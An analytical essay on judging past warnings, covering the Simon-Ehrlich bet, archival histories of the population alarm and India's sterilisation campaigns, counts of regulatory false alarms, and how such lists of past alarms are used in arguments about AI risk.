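Meadows pointed out that metal prices had been at a peak in 1980. To find out how much the starting date mattered, Kiel and colleagues repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average profit of 12.8 percent. If each bet had lasted 25 years, he would have won 59.5 percent of 84. The real bet fell in one of his 15 worst decades, and his best was 1998 to 2008.

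Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the Simon-Ehrlich bet as an investment, with Ehrlich owning the metals and Simon betting against them. The blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes the result of their simulation, in which Simon won 37 percent of the time. Emmett and Grabowski also found that Ehrlich would still have lost in the 1980s if the bet had covered a wider range of resources, though he might have lost a few hundred dollars less.

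These studies are good evidence that Simon was lucky in his decade, but weaker evidence that metals are becoming scarcer. The 99 periods overlap heavily (1950–60 and 1951–61 share nine years), and a century contains only ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, who used separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of the ten, and also a single bet over the whole century. Ehrlich's average profit is also less impressive than it looks. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, it ends where it began, but the average of the two returns (plus 100 and minus 50 percent) is a gain of 25 percent.

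Econlib (2025) quotes a comparison in which the five metals cost about the same as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. This long-run stability fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's, regardless of who would have won their bet in a typical decade.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects to using the bet to test whether the world is running out of any resource, arguing that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much is left. If he is right, repeating the bet would not settle the question, however many times it was done.

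### The rematch that Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who had co-written the "nuclear autumn" article, offered Simon 15 new bets at $1,000 each. *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* lists several of them, including bets that 2002–04 would be warmer than 1992–94 and that the air would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994. Others concerned cropland per person, ocean fish, firewood, AIDS deaths and the gap between rich and poor.

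Simon turned down all the proposed bets because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. He compared himself to a man who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and finds that his opponents will bet only on the condition of the track.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, worked out what would have happened. Bryan Caplan's *Truth Serum* reports their count:

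| Period | Ehrlich and Schneider | Simon | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten years of the offer | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Extended to the latest data | 9 | 3 | 3 |

AIDS deaths rose sharply, as Ehrlich and Schneider had expected, but later fell steeply, so the result on that measure depends on the end date. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won nearly everything, losing only on skin cancer. Life expectancy rose by 2.6 years in the first decade, and by 2018 it had reached 72.6 years, 6.5 more than in 1994. People also ate more fish per head, if farmed fish are included.

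Desrochers and colleagues conclude that the evidence largely supported Simon again, which is generous to him given the score of 11 to 1. Their criticism of the choice of bets is reasonable, though. Even an optimistic economist in 1995 would have expected more carbon dioxide in the air ten years later, and life expectancy had already been rising for decades. As with the uneventful New Year of 2000, an outcome that both sides expect does little to show which of them is right. Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about whether environmental damage would eventually reduce human welfare, and none of the proposed bets tested that.

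Caplan, by contrast, thinks a bet carries weight only because both sides have agreed on the measure beforehand, so nobody won or lost the rematch. He also finds the 15 claims much milder than Ehrlich's books, and attributes this to the prospect of losing money. That may be the best argument for asking forecasters to bet, but it doesn't mean they will learn from losing. Meadows describes another bet from the same time, in which the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser because 1990 was a record warm year. Ellsaesser paid, attributed the loss to luck and kept his opinion.

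### Claims with no due date

Ehrlich also wrote that one or two billion people could live in reasonable comfort for perhaps 1,000 years if they were careful with resources. More than eight billion people are alive today. He could have answered that today's population is using up what later generations will need, and no statistic from the 1970s or the 2020s can settle that. His famine predictions can be scored because they had a deadline. Judging a limit that may lie centuries away requires other evidence, such as data on soils, water and energy.

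The score has some bearing on policy but can't settle it. In his last chapter, Ehrlich offers a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that even if he were wrong, people would be better fed, better housed and happier for having followed his advice. This assumes that the advice could do no harm. Cutting off food to India as a hopeless case would have been a catastrophe if the case was not hopeless, so the failed forecast removes the main argument for doing it. The failure does less to weaken the case for voluntary contraception, because people may want it whether or not a famine is coming.

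Scoring Ehrlich's predictions does not explain why so many people believed him. He was writing just after two years of agricultural disasters that, according to the United Nations' food agency, had wiped out a decade of progress in developing countries. The experts he quoted were nearly as gloomy as he was. He knew that the 1967 harvest had been good, but attributed it largely to the weather.

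## The population alarm in archives: where it came from and what it did

The historians Thomas Robertson, Emily Merchant, Matthew Connelly and Paul Sabin have used letters, minutes and interviews to study where the fear of overpopulation came from and what people did because of it. They ask who raised the alarm, who funded it and who suffered under the remedies. Checking whether Ehrlich's forecasts came true doesn't answer these questions, and even a forecaster who was always right could be judged badly for the suffering the remedies caused.

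### An alarm with earlier owners

Ehrlich took his title from *The Population Bomb*, a pamphlet that the businessman and peace activist Hugh Moore published in 1954 and kept reissuing for about 15 years. In *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, Merchant (2022) uses Moore's letters to trace the idea further back. Moore took up the subject after reading *Road to Survival*, a 1948 bestseller by the ornithologist William Vogt. He followed its footnotes to Guy Irving Burch, a eugenicist who campaigned against immigration and had been writing about a "population explosion" since 1937. According to Smithsonian magazine, Ehrlich discovered Vogt's book separately, as a student, when his housemates were passing it around.

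Moore mailed Ehrlich's book to his supporters and told them in a letter that it expressed his own view. By then he and General William Draper were running newspaper advertisements that blamed population growth for crime, pollution and rising taxes. They had founded the committee behind these advertisements at the request of Reimert Ravenholt. Ravenholt headed the population office at the American aid agency USAID, and he wanted public pressure to win a bigger budget for its existing programme.

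Robertson's *The Malthusian Moment* (2012) explains why so many Americans were ready to listen. (The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food.) During the Cold War, American planners reasoned that overpopulation made countries poor and that poverty made them communist. They most feared losing India. At home, the baby boom, crowded cities and race riots made the same explanation seem to fit America. Hamblin (2013), in *Roundtable*, quotes Robertson's phrase for this, an "unusual alignment" of forces, which lasted from the 1940s to the early 1970s. During that period, President Lyndon Johnson and the conservative writer William F. Buckley could both worry about population.

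Robertson's explanation nearly follows the rule of symmetry, because the Cold War and the riots would explain the fear equally well if the famines had come. He also finds that the proposed remedies could be very liberating or very repressive, which makes it harder to judge the warning by its consequences. The alarm helped build both the American environmental movement and the case for population control abroad.

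The public health scholar Mohan Rao (2012), in *Apocalypse Now!*, praises Robertson's wide range of sources but objects that Robertson includes no evidence from the victims and gives the alarmists far more space than their critics. The missing evidence matters to anyone adding up harms and benefits, because Robertson's sources are much better for the American benefits than for the harms elsewhere.

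### Two sciences of population

Merchant found that biologists and demographers (social scientists who study births, deaths and migration) had disagreed about overpopulation from the start. She used the archives of both groups, their employers and their funders, along with oral histories recorded over 40 years.

In the 1920s the biologists Raymond Pearl and Edward East argued with Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, statisticians at a life insurance company. Both sides accepted that American population growth had slowed after the First World War. The biologists took this to mean that the country was nearing the limit of its food supply, while the statisticians thought it was heading for a shortage of people. The biologists wanted to restrict immigration, and the statisticians, both born in Europe, did not. Merchant explains both readings by the same kinds of causes, and the data of the time could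 not show which was right.

The statisticians' methods became the basis of demography. After the Second World War, demographers developed their own economic idea of overpopulation. They believed a poor country was in trouble if its population grew faster than its output, and their theory contained no natural limit to growth. In 1958 the demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover published a simulation for India. They calculated that income per head would be 40 percent higher over the next 30 years if the birth rate fell by half. Merchant says their assumptions entirely determined this result, but campaigners presented it to governments around the world as proof. Nobody produced a comparable study of population and the environment.

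Most demographers doubted the biologists' claims but kept quiet because public fear brought money for demography. They broke with the biologists after 1968, when Ehrlich and his allies called for limits on childbearing in the United States too. Coale told his colleagues that a population half the size could ruin its rivers just as thoroughly if it dumped waste without restriction. Even then, most of the criticism stayed within the profession. An internal memorandum of 1970 from the Population Council, which funded much of the field, called Ehrlich's organisation Zero Population Growth "a cult paying lip service to ecology". Ehrlich had written to an associate in 1969 that the Council "hates my guts".

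These papers are good evidence because the people who wrote them had no reason to pose for the public. Like the transcript of the 1976 Bethesda meeting on recombinant DNA, they show that experts agreed on less than outsiders believed. Merchant concludes that there has never been a scientific consensus on population and the environment, and she faults Connelly and Robertson for giving the impression that there was one. Her conclusion is narrow, though, because most demographers did agree that rapid population growth held back poor countries. Governments acted on that belief, and Merchant herself says that demographers helped to justify repressive programmes too.

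She is less convincing about motives. She writes that environmental campaigners wanted fewer people mainly to avoid regulation. She quotes a 1976 statement in which Zero Population Growth accepted less environmental protection if the alternative was a lower standard of living or more government control. That motive hardly fits Ehrlich, who took up population after his campaign to regulate pesticides failed.

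Merchant argues that one of the alarm's main harms was distraction, because people who blamed overpopulation paid less attention to how factories and farms polluted. This claim depends on what those people would have done without the alarm. It can't have distracted everyone, since the United States passed its landmark environmental laws in the 1970s, when the alarm was still widespread.

### India before and after 1968

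Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) is about what the alarm did to people. According to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, the archives he used included those of Planned Parenthood and the newly opened Vatican Secret Archives. He follows foundations, charities, United Nations agencies and governments across borders, and his story culminates in India's sterilisation camps and China's one-child policy. He distinguishes family planning, in which people decide for themselves how many children to have, from population control, in which someone else sets a target for them.

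Connelly is open about his sympathies. He is the youngest of eight children and dedicated the book to his parents "for having so many children", though The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning gone awry* considered it fairly balanced. People with very different politics admire it. Rao (2008), in *Playing God*, recommended it to feminists and health activists. Bet On It's *India, 1977* praises it from a libertarian point of view and quotes its list of things Indians could get only with proof of sterilisation, including irrigation water and rickshaw licences.

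The Emergency in India began in June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and had thousands of people arrested. During it, government employees had to meet sterilisation quotas, but they could do so by finding someone else to have the operation. Mytheli Sreenivas's *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* describes the effects in one Delhi neighbourhood, drawing on research by the anthropologist Emma Tarlo. A schoolteacher announced that pupils would fail their exams if their parents did not hand over sterilisation certificates. Middlemen bought and sold the certificates. People passed the demand on to others until it reached those who had nothing to trade except their own sterilisation.

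The government figures that Sreenivas uses may be imprecise, but they show a rise that began long before Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968. This suggests that the book did not set all this off.

| Year | Sterilisations in India | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Just over 7,000 | The government sets up a family planning board |
| 1964 | Nearly 270,000 | Officials go out to find people instead of waiting in clinics |
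| 1967–68 | 1.8 million | Payments in every state, after years of drought |
| 1975–76 | Over 2.6 million | The Emergency begins |
| 1976–77 | 8.2 million | Higher targets and payments, services withheld |
| 1977–78 | Less than 1 million | The Emergency is over |

Smithsonian magazine's figure of more than eight million sterilisations for 1975 alone seems to belong to 1976–77. India was already sterilising people at more than a fifth of its later peak rate before *The Population Bomb* was published.

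Much of that early work was already coercive. Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, describes how the central government began in 1966 to pay the states 30 rupees for each vasectomy and 40 for each woman sterilised. The states could divide the money between patients, staff and the "motivators" who brought patients in. That winter there was a famine in Bihar. About 100,000 people there came forward in 1966–67 to be sterilised or fitted with an intrauterine device (IUD), and 200,000 the year after, most of whom chose sterilisation, which paid more.

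Whether a payment counts as coercion depends partly on the definition, but a hungry man who accepts money for a vasectomy has not chosen very freely. The mass camps of the early 1970s offered men 70 to 150 rupees, and most of these men earned less than 100 rupees a month. Vasectomies fell sharply when budget cuts ended the payments, which suggests that many of the men had come for the money. Direct force is harder to find in the archives because officials who called the programme voluntary had little reason to record it.

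The doctors who promoted the IUD had also openly accepted that it might harm some patients. At a Population Council conference in New York in 1962, Robert Wilson told his colleagues to stop thinking like doctors with a single patient. He admitted that doctors might occasionally fit the device in the wrong woman and cause complications, but suggested that a single patient might be "expendable in the general scheme of things", particularly if an infection left her sterile without killing her. The Council later sent India a million unsterilised IUDs, with one inserter for every 20.

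The wider alarm is more likely than Ehrlich's book to have caused the early coercion, but it wasn't the only cause. Johnson's government linked food aid to population control during the shortages of the mid-1960s. A Population Council employee noted in 1965 that several Indians had told him their government did whatever the Ford Foundation said about family planning. But foreign money never exceeded 10 percent of India's health budget, and Indian leaders had their own reasons. In 1940 a planning committee of the Congress party had warned that the lower castes would come to predominate because the upper castes were more likely to use contraception. In 1967 the new health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, wanted to make sterilisation compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Chandrasekhar had therefore already proposed such a policy when Ehrlich argued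 that the United States should press other governments to launch vasectomy campaigns.

The forecast of famine is weakest as an explanation for 1976, the worst year. New varieties of wheat and rice had raised harvests by then and food imports were falling, yet the government sterilised more people than ever. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), Rebecca Williams uses the papers of the commission that investigated the Emergency to argue that officials saw sterilisation as a technical cure for poverty. Aiyar (2025), in *The Emergency and Politics of the Body*, puts more weight on Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, who used the programme to strengthen his hold on the Congress party. Both explanations can be right, because the economic argument made sterilisation respectable, and Gandhi, who held no official post, could then use it to show his power.

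The table and Aiyar's figure of about 1.7 million operations a year for the decade before September 1976 allow a rough estimate of what would have happened in other circumstances. India would probably have sterilised nearly as many people without Ehrlich's book, since the payments, targets and motivators were in place before he published it. It seems very unlikely that the country would have reached 8.2 million in a year if democracy had not been suspended, because the number fell by almost nine-tenths once the suspension ended. It is much harder to say how many people India would have sterilised if there had been no alarm since the 1940s.

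Ehrlich may have had more influence on what outsiders were willing to praise. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, welcomed the sterilisations as a sign that India was at last dealing with its population problem, and the United Nations gave Indira Gandhi its population award in 1983. Ehrlich's decade of popular books and television appearances could well have made such praise easier. Sreenivas and Prakash both quote him as an illustration of the mood in the West rather than as a cause of the sterilisations.

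The evidence on China is thinner. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* in *Nature* says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the one-child policy, but names no Chinese official who read it. Merchant cites research by Susan Greenhalgh showing that in the 1970s natural scientists displaced social scientists as the authorities on Chinese population policy. The natural scientists' papers would be the place to look for Ehrlich's influence.

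Connelly sees Indira Gandhi's heavy defeat in the 1977 Indian election as the voters' rejection of population control. Sreenivas thinks this overstates the case. The Congress party did worst in the states where it had sterilised the most people, but Gandhi was back in office three years later. The new government stopped relying on vasectomies, which people associated with the Emergency, and sterilised mostly women instead. Merchant quotes Coale as saying in a 1988 interview, eleven years after the election, that forced contraception is more likely to bring down the government than to lower the birth rate.

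### Ehrlich and Simon as a pair

Sabin's *The Bet* (2013) is about a different kind of harm. He wanted to understand the conflicts around the environmental movement of the 1970s, and chose Ehrlich and Simon because their wager made a good story. He told Grist that he had interviewed Ehrlich a couple of times but never met Simon, who died in 1998.

Sabin's main finding concerns what the quarrel did to both men and their causes. Weeks (2014), in *The Bet*, a review of the book, quotes his view that intelligent people are "drawn to vilify their opponents". Sabin credits environmental scientists like Ehrlich with helping to avert real ecological disasters and prepare the way for the laws of the 1970s. But because the famines never came, opponents could more easily dismiss environmentalists as prophets of doom, and after 1990 many commentators treated Simon's win as a refutation of environmental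 warnings in general. Simon was right that scarcity can lead to innovation, but he put too much faith in markets, which can't easily deal with a problem like climate change. Each man ended up feeling that the other side was winning. In the 1990s Simon wrote *Hoodwinking the Nation*, and Ehrlich co-wrote *Betrayal of Science and Reason*.

Sabin thinks that extreme predictions may sometimes spur people to act, but that they discredit a cause over time if its leaders never admit that earlier predictions failed. He thinks the result has been a stalemate since the Reagan years, in which neither side has been able to improve environmental laws much. Remapping Debate reports his view that climate politics is stuck in the same way.

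This is plausible but difficult to test. Companies that sell coal and oil would have fought climate laws even if Ehrlich had kept to his research on butterflies, and Hoff, the historian who wants the warning reconsidered, attributes much of Ehrlich's fall from favour to American politics rather than to his errors. Pairing Ehrlich with Simon is a fair way to compare their ideas, but a story about two American professors and their reputations leaves little room for the people in the sterilisation camps, who suffered losses that have no equivalent on Simon's side.

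### The verdicts of March 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and the obituaries show how little the histories had settled. The New York Times wrote that he had faced criticism when his predictions "proved premature", as quoted in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*. "Premature" implies that the famines are still coming. A second Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*, objected that most of the predictions were simply wrong. "Wrong" is more accurate for famines that Ehrlich had dated to the 1970s. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* used both words, reporting that critics thought his predictions "may have been premature or wrong".

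Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* judges Ehrlich almost entirely by his forecasts and calls him a reverse Cassandra, a false prophet whom many people believed. It quotes his demand for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", but spends most of its space on death rates, calories and metals. It mentions China's one-child policy mainly because the country's population is now expected to shrink.

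Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, is kinder, calling the warnings overstated but plausible for their time. He points out that Norman Borlaug, who led the development of the new wheats, partly agreed with them. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug described the higher harvests as a temporary reprieve and said that population control was essential too. This is a fair defence of Ehrlich's worry about food, but not of compulsory population control.

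The *Nature* obituary, by the geographer Danny Dorling, gave more weight to consequences. Dorling held that Ehrlich's emphasis on numbers had influenced oppressive policies, and added that Ehrlich never expressed regret. But he also credited *The Population Bomb* with encouraging access to contraception and abortion around the world. If such general evidence is enough to give the book part of the blame for sterilisation in India, it is also enough to give it part of the credit for access to contraception.

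The most useful distinction came from an interested party. Population Connection, which Ehrlich helped to found, still campaigns against population growth. Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death*, wrote on its behalf that critics blame him for India's sterilisations and China's one-child policy, and that "whether true or not", his openness to coercion deserved criticism. She was surprised that most of the coverage had dwelt on the failed famines instead. (She also argued that he had been right about the environment, because modern farming fed more people at nature's expense.)

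Nater's phrase separates the charge that Ehrlich recommended coercion from the charge that he caused it. The other obituaries combine the two. Ehrlich's book shows that he recommended coercion. Historians need the archives to determine whether his recommendation caused any, and the Indian evidence suggests that it added little to what was already under way. Smithsonian magazine reported in 2018 that he did not see himself as responsible for the abuses. He had a reasonable case that he did not cause them, but that does not excuse his advice.

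Neither charge depends on whether the famines came. The famine in Bihar in 1966–67 was real, but paying starving people to be sterilised was still a bad remedy, because preventing later births would not feed anyone that winter. The Emergency's sterilisation quotas would likewise have been no better in a famine. A warning can do harm through the remedies it is used to justify, even when the danger is real. It can also do some good when there is no danger, if the remedy is something people want anyway.

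## Lists of past alarms and their use in arguments about AI

A historian can spend years in the archives judging a single warning. People who want to know how often warnings come true usually save time by collecting many of them, noting how each one ended, and counting the outcomes. Such lists are now common in arguments about AI, where they are used mostly by people who think the danger is imaginary, but the most careful list covers food, chemicals and disease.

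### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Critics say it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007) by collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from four publications, including *Junk Science Judo*. For each case, they checked the conclusions of international panels or, if there were none, of national agencies or scientific journals.

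A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk, not merely studied it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner print the whole list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and their verdicts total as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
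|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

In January 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disease was more common among those who had received the vaccine. The flu never came back. The other three cases were a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; the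 US government's long reluctance to allow irradiated food; and a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn against a blight that returned but did much less damage than it had the year before.

Hansen and colleagues examined 88 accusations of false alarm and found that four, or about one in 22, held up by their standard. Because they started from accusations rather than from all warnings, the figure doesn't measure how often warnings prove false.

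That standard is hard to meet, because proof of safety is rare. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. The first test also excludes the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, simply because no government restricted the vaccine. In the ordinary sense of the term, it is one of the clearest false alarms on the list. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would raise the total to 15 of the 56 cases that are not still open, or 27 percent. (That is too generous to the critics. One of the eleven concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.)

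Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues had called many risks "real" on weak grounds, for example because regulators had assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil, or because a study had found a statistical association that might not be causal. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would also explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false alarms. At least one of the 28 "real" risks supports his criticism, since the list includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration considers safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they tried to make their method open enough for others to repeat.

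Hansen and Tickner's chapter belongs to the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, from 2001, contained only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. The two volumes can't establish that, because nobody drew the false alarms and the ignored warnings from the same set of cases.

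### A list made before the answers were known

One way around this problem is to use cases that someone else chose before the outcomes were known. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher, Edward Lawless, had described in 1977, and judged a generation later whether the warnings had been valid. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, published by Resources for the Future, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 percent) were not.

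Much of the gap between Mazur's figure and that of Hansen and colleagues comes from definitions. In 1959, for example, Americans stopped buying cranberries because of a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Resources for the Future calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider the question unresolved.

Mazur also looked for signs that people at the time could have used to tell which warnings were true. Warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from government officials or campaigners, and when the news wasn't already full of other threats. Hype made no difference, which is relevant when critics of nuclear winter point to Sagan's publicity campaign. These patterns are weak because they rest on only 31 cases, and Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides in *Silent Spring* is an exception to the first two.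 Applied to AI, they give mixed results, since both laboratory researchers and campaigners have issued warnings, at a time when there are many other threats.

Historians have mostly preferred a few detailed cases to a count. *Exploring Apocalyptica* (Uekötter 2018) collects studies of environmental alarms, including a scare about wood shortages in early modern German states, *The Limits to Growth* (a 1972 computer study of the world's future), and the fear in the 1980s that Germany's forests were dying. According to the publisher, the book shows that environmentalists were less apocalyptic than people think, and that other groups were far more enthusiastic about doom. If so, many lists blame the wrong people. The book also describes how, in each case, people concentrated on the impending disaster and ignored large, long-term problems. A count would miss this harm, which can occur whether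 or not the alarm is true.

### The lists in the AI debate

The shortest list, in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), has overpopulation as its only entry. The article compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It portrays both men as fatalists who will never admit a mistake, and asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would concede that he was wrong.

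The question is fair. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates for AI, so nobody can score him as they can score Ehrlich. Others do, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or by 2043 at the latest. But the comparison with Ehrlich can show only that one confident man was wrong about food. The article's better arguments don't depend on Ehrlich. One is that chess, where computers beat everyone, is a poor model of the world because a program can practise it millions of times.

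James Lewis gives a longer list in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and mentions the population bomb, peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse. The list is very mixed, since the zombie apocalypse was never a serious prediction and there was an energy crisis in the 1970s.

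Lewis's list of imaginary catastrophes also includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed only seven million in three years. But seven million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported, and the World Health Organization estimated the full toll at about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. The prediction came within a factor of two or so, months before the event, which makes it an odd choice for the list. Lewis recommends Sabin's *The Bet* for more misplaced fears, although Sabin credits environmental scientists with helping to avert real disasters.

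People who believe AI is dangerous also make such lists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite leaded petrol and Chernobyl as risks that people played down. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) responds with predictions that failed, "from Malthus’s population apocalypse to Y2K", and adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Y2K is a doubtful example of a failed prediction, because people repaired so many of the faults. Nanotechnology is a much better example, because Yudkowsky made a similar argument about it and gave a date that has passed. The reviewer still recommends the book, reasoning that a serial doom-monger can be right.

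In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor asks why people keep predicting disaster. He finds no popular fear that technology would end civilisation until just after the First World War. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected air power to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Landau-Taylor lists later fears of radioactive fallout, famine, exhausted mines, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

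Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Then some of them argue, on looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He sees the same leap from "possible" to "soon" in arguments about AI.

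Landau-Taylor's account of how fears spread is plausible. But people eager to hear predictions of doom will welcome true warnings as readily as false ones, so his account gives a reason to distrust a warning's popularity, not its content. He more or less grants this when he says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

His list is weaker than his explanation, partly because it includes among the failed apocalypses harms that, by his own description, people averted. He says that scrubbers, better incinerators and lined landfills solved pollution, and that most wealthy countries required such improvements in the 1970s. He says much the same about acid rain and ozone-destroying chemicals, both of which Hansen and Tickner class as real risks. He also counts Baldwin as wrong because the Second World War killed "only" about seven percent of Europeans. Baldwin was wrong if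 the test is whether civilisation ended, but almost any warning fails that test, including some that everyone should have heeded.

### What the other side replies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to a comparison between fears about AI and old fears about coffee by arguing that one failed warning proves only that warnings sometimes fail, which everybody knew. He said that for every moral panic he could name a danger that people had ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol or OxyContin. In his view, anyone who uses the panics as evidence has to show that they are more common than the ignored dangers.

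He also explains why an example's weight as evidence depends so much on how it was found. Suppose a hundred things help to win a war, and someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory reports that Russia has good tanks. This is almost no evidence, because they could have found something in Russia's favor whichever side was stronger. If tanks had been picked at random from the hundred, the same fact would count for a little.

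Alexander admits that his own side does this too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander found the story a useful lesson in humility about AI until he noticed that it had the same form as the argument about coffee.

Another reply is that the old fears were much smaller than the lists suggest. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 describes the usual list, which includes the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work. Power looms did put Britain's handloom weavers out of work. Victorian doctors worried that the shaking of trains would drive passengers mad, but they did not think it would kill everyone. One man did sue in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought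 it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but almost all physicists thought he was wrong.

AI researchers have not reassured the public in the same way. The Guardian cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave 9 percent. Landau-Taylor sees no value in collecting researchers' guesses about when superhuman AI will arrive, and guesses about extinction are presumably no better. Still, the survey is good evidence that experts as well as amateurs are worried this time.

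### Ten invented warnings

A list of past alarms can mislead even if every entry is accurate, because a writer can only list the cases he or she remembers. People often forget that something was once a warning after it comes true. They know that lead is poisonous, for example, without thinking of that as a warning that proved correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings were right, and that a writer remembers 60 percent of the false alarms but only 20 percent of the correct warnings. The list will have 30 false alarms and 10 correct warnings, so false alarms will make up 75 percent of it instead of 50 percent.

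The bias can also go the other way, since a list of only the experts who turned out to be right makes expert warnings look far more reliable than they are. Bayesian Investor (2018) reviews the book *Warnings*, which tells the story of an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer, who picks investments for a living, points out that thousands of equally competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company.

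Then the author has to decide how each case ended. Here are ten invented warnings.

| Number of warnings | What happened | Judged by outcome alone | After recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The hazard was real and the harm came | True | True |
| 2 | The hazard was real and people prevented the harm | False alarm | True |
| 5 | There was no hazard | False alarm | False alarm |
| **False alarms** | | **7 of 10 (70%)** | **5 of 10 (50%)** |

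Reclassifying two cases changes the odds that a warning is false from more than 2:1 to even. Leaving both out as undecidable gives five false warnings out of eight, or 62.5 percent. All three figures come from the same ten events, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which method produced it.

Real lists are worse, because it is rarely obvious which cases belong in the middle row. People still disagree about whether Y2K, nuclear winter, recombinant DNA and the population bomb belong there, so a list of just those four could have a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on how its author classified them.

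Even if ten cases were chosen at random and coded perfectly, five false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 percent, because the sample is so small.

### The entry nobody could add

People who survived famines, plagues and wars have been able to record them, but nobody could record the extinction of humanity. This matters for AI because the most extreme warnings are about exactly that. Suppose ten technologies had each carried a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving them all would be

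0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each of the ten alarms had carried only a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, the probability of survival would have been about 0.999. In both cases the survivors would have the same list of ten alarms and no extinctions. Any living author could make Landau-Taylor's remark that civilisation has not been destroyed so far.

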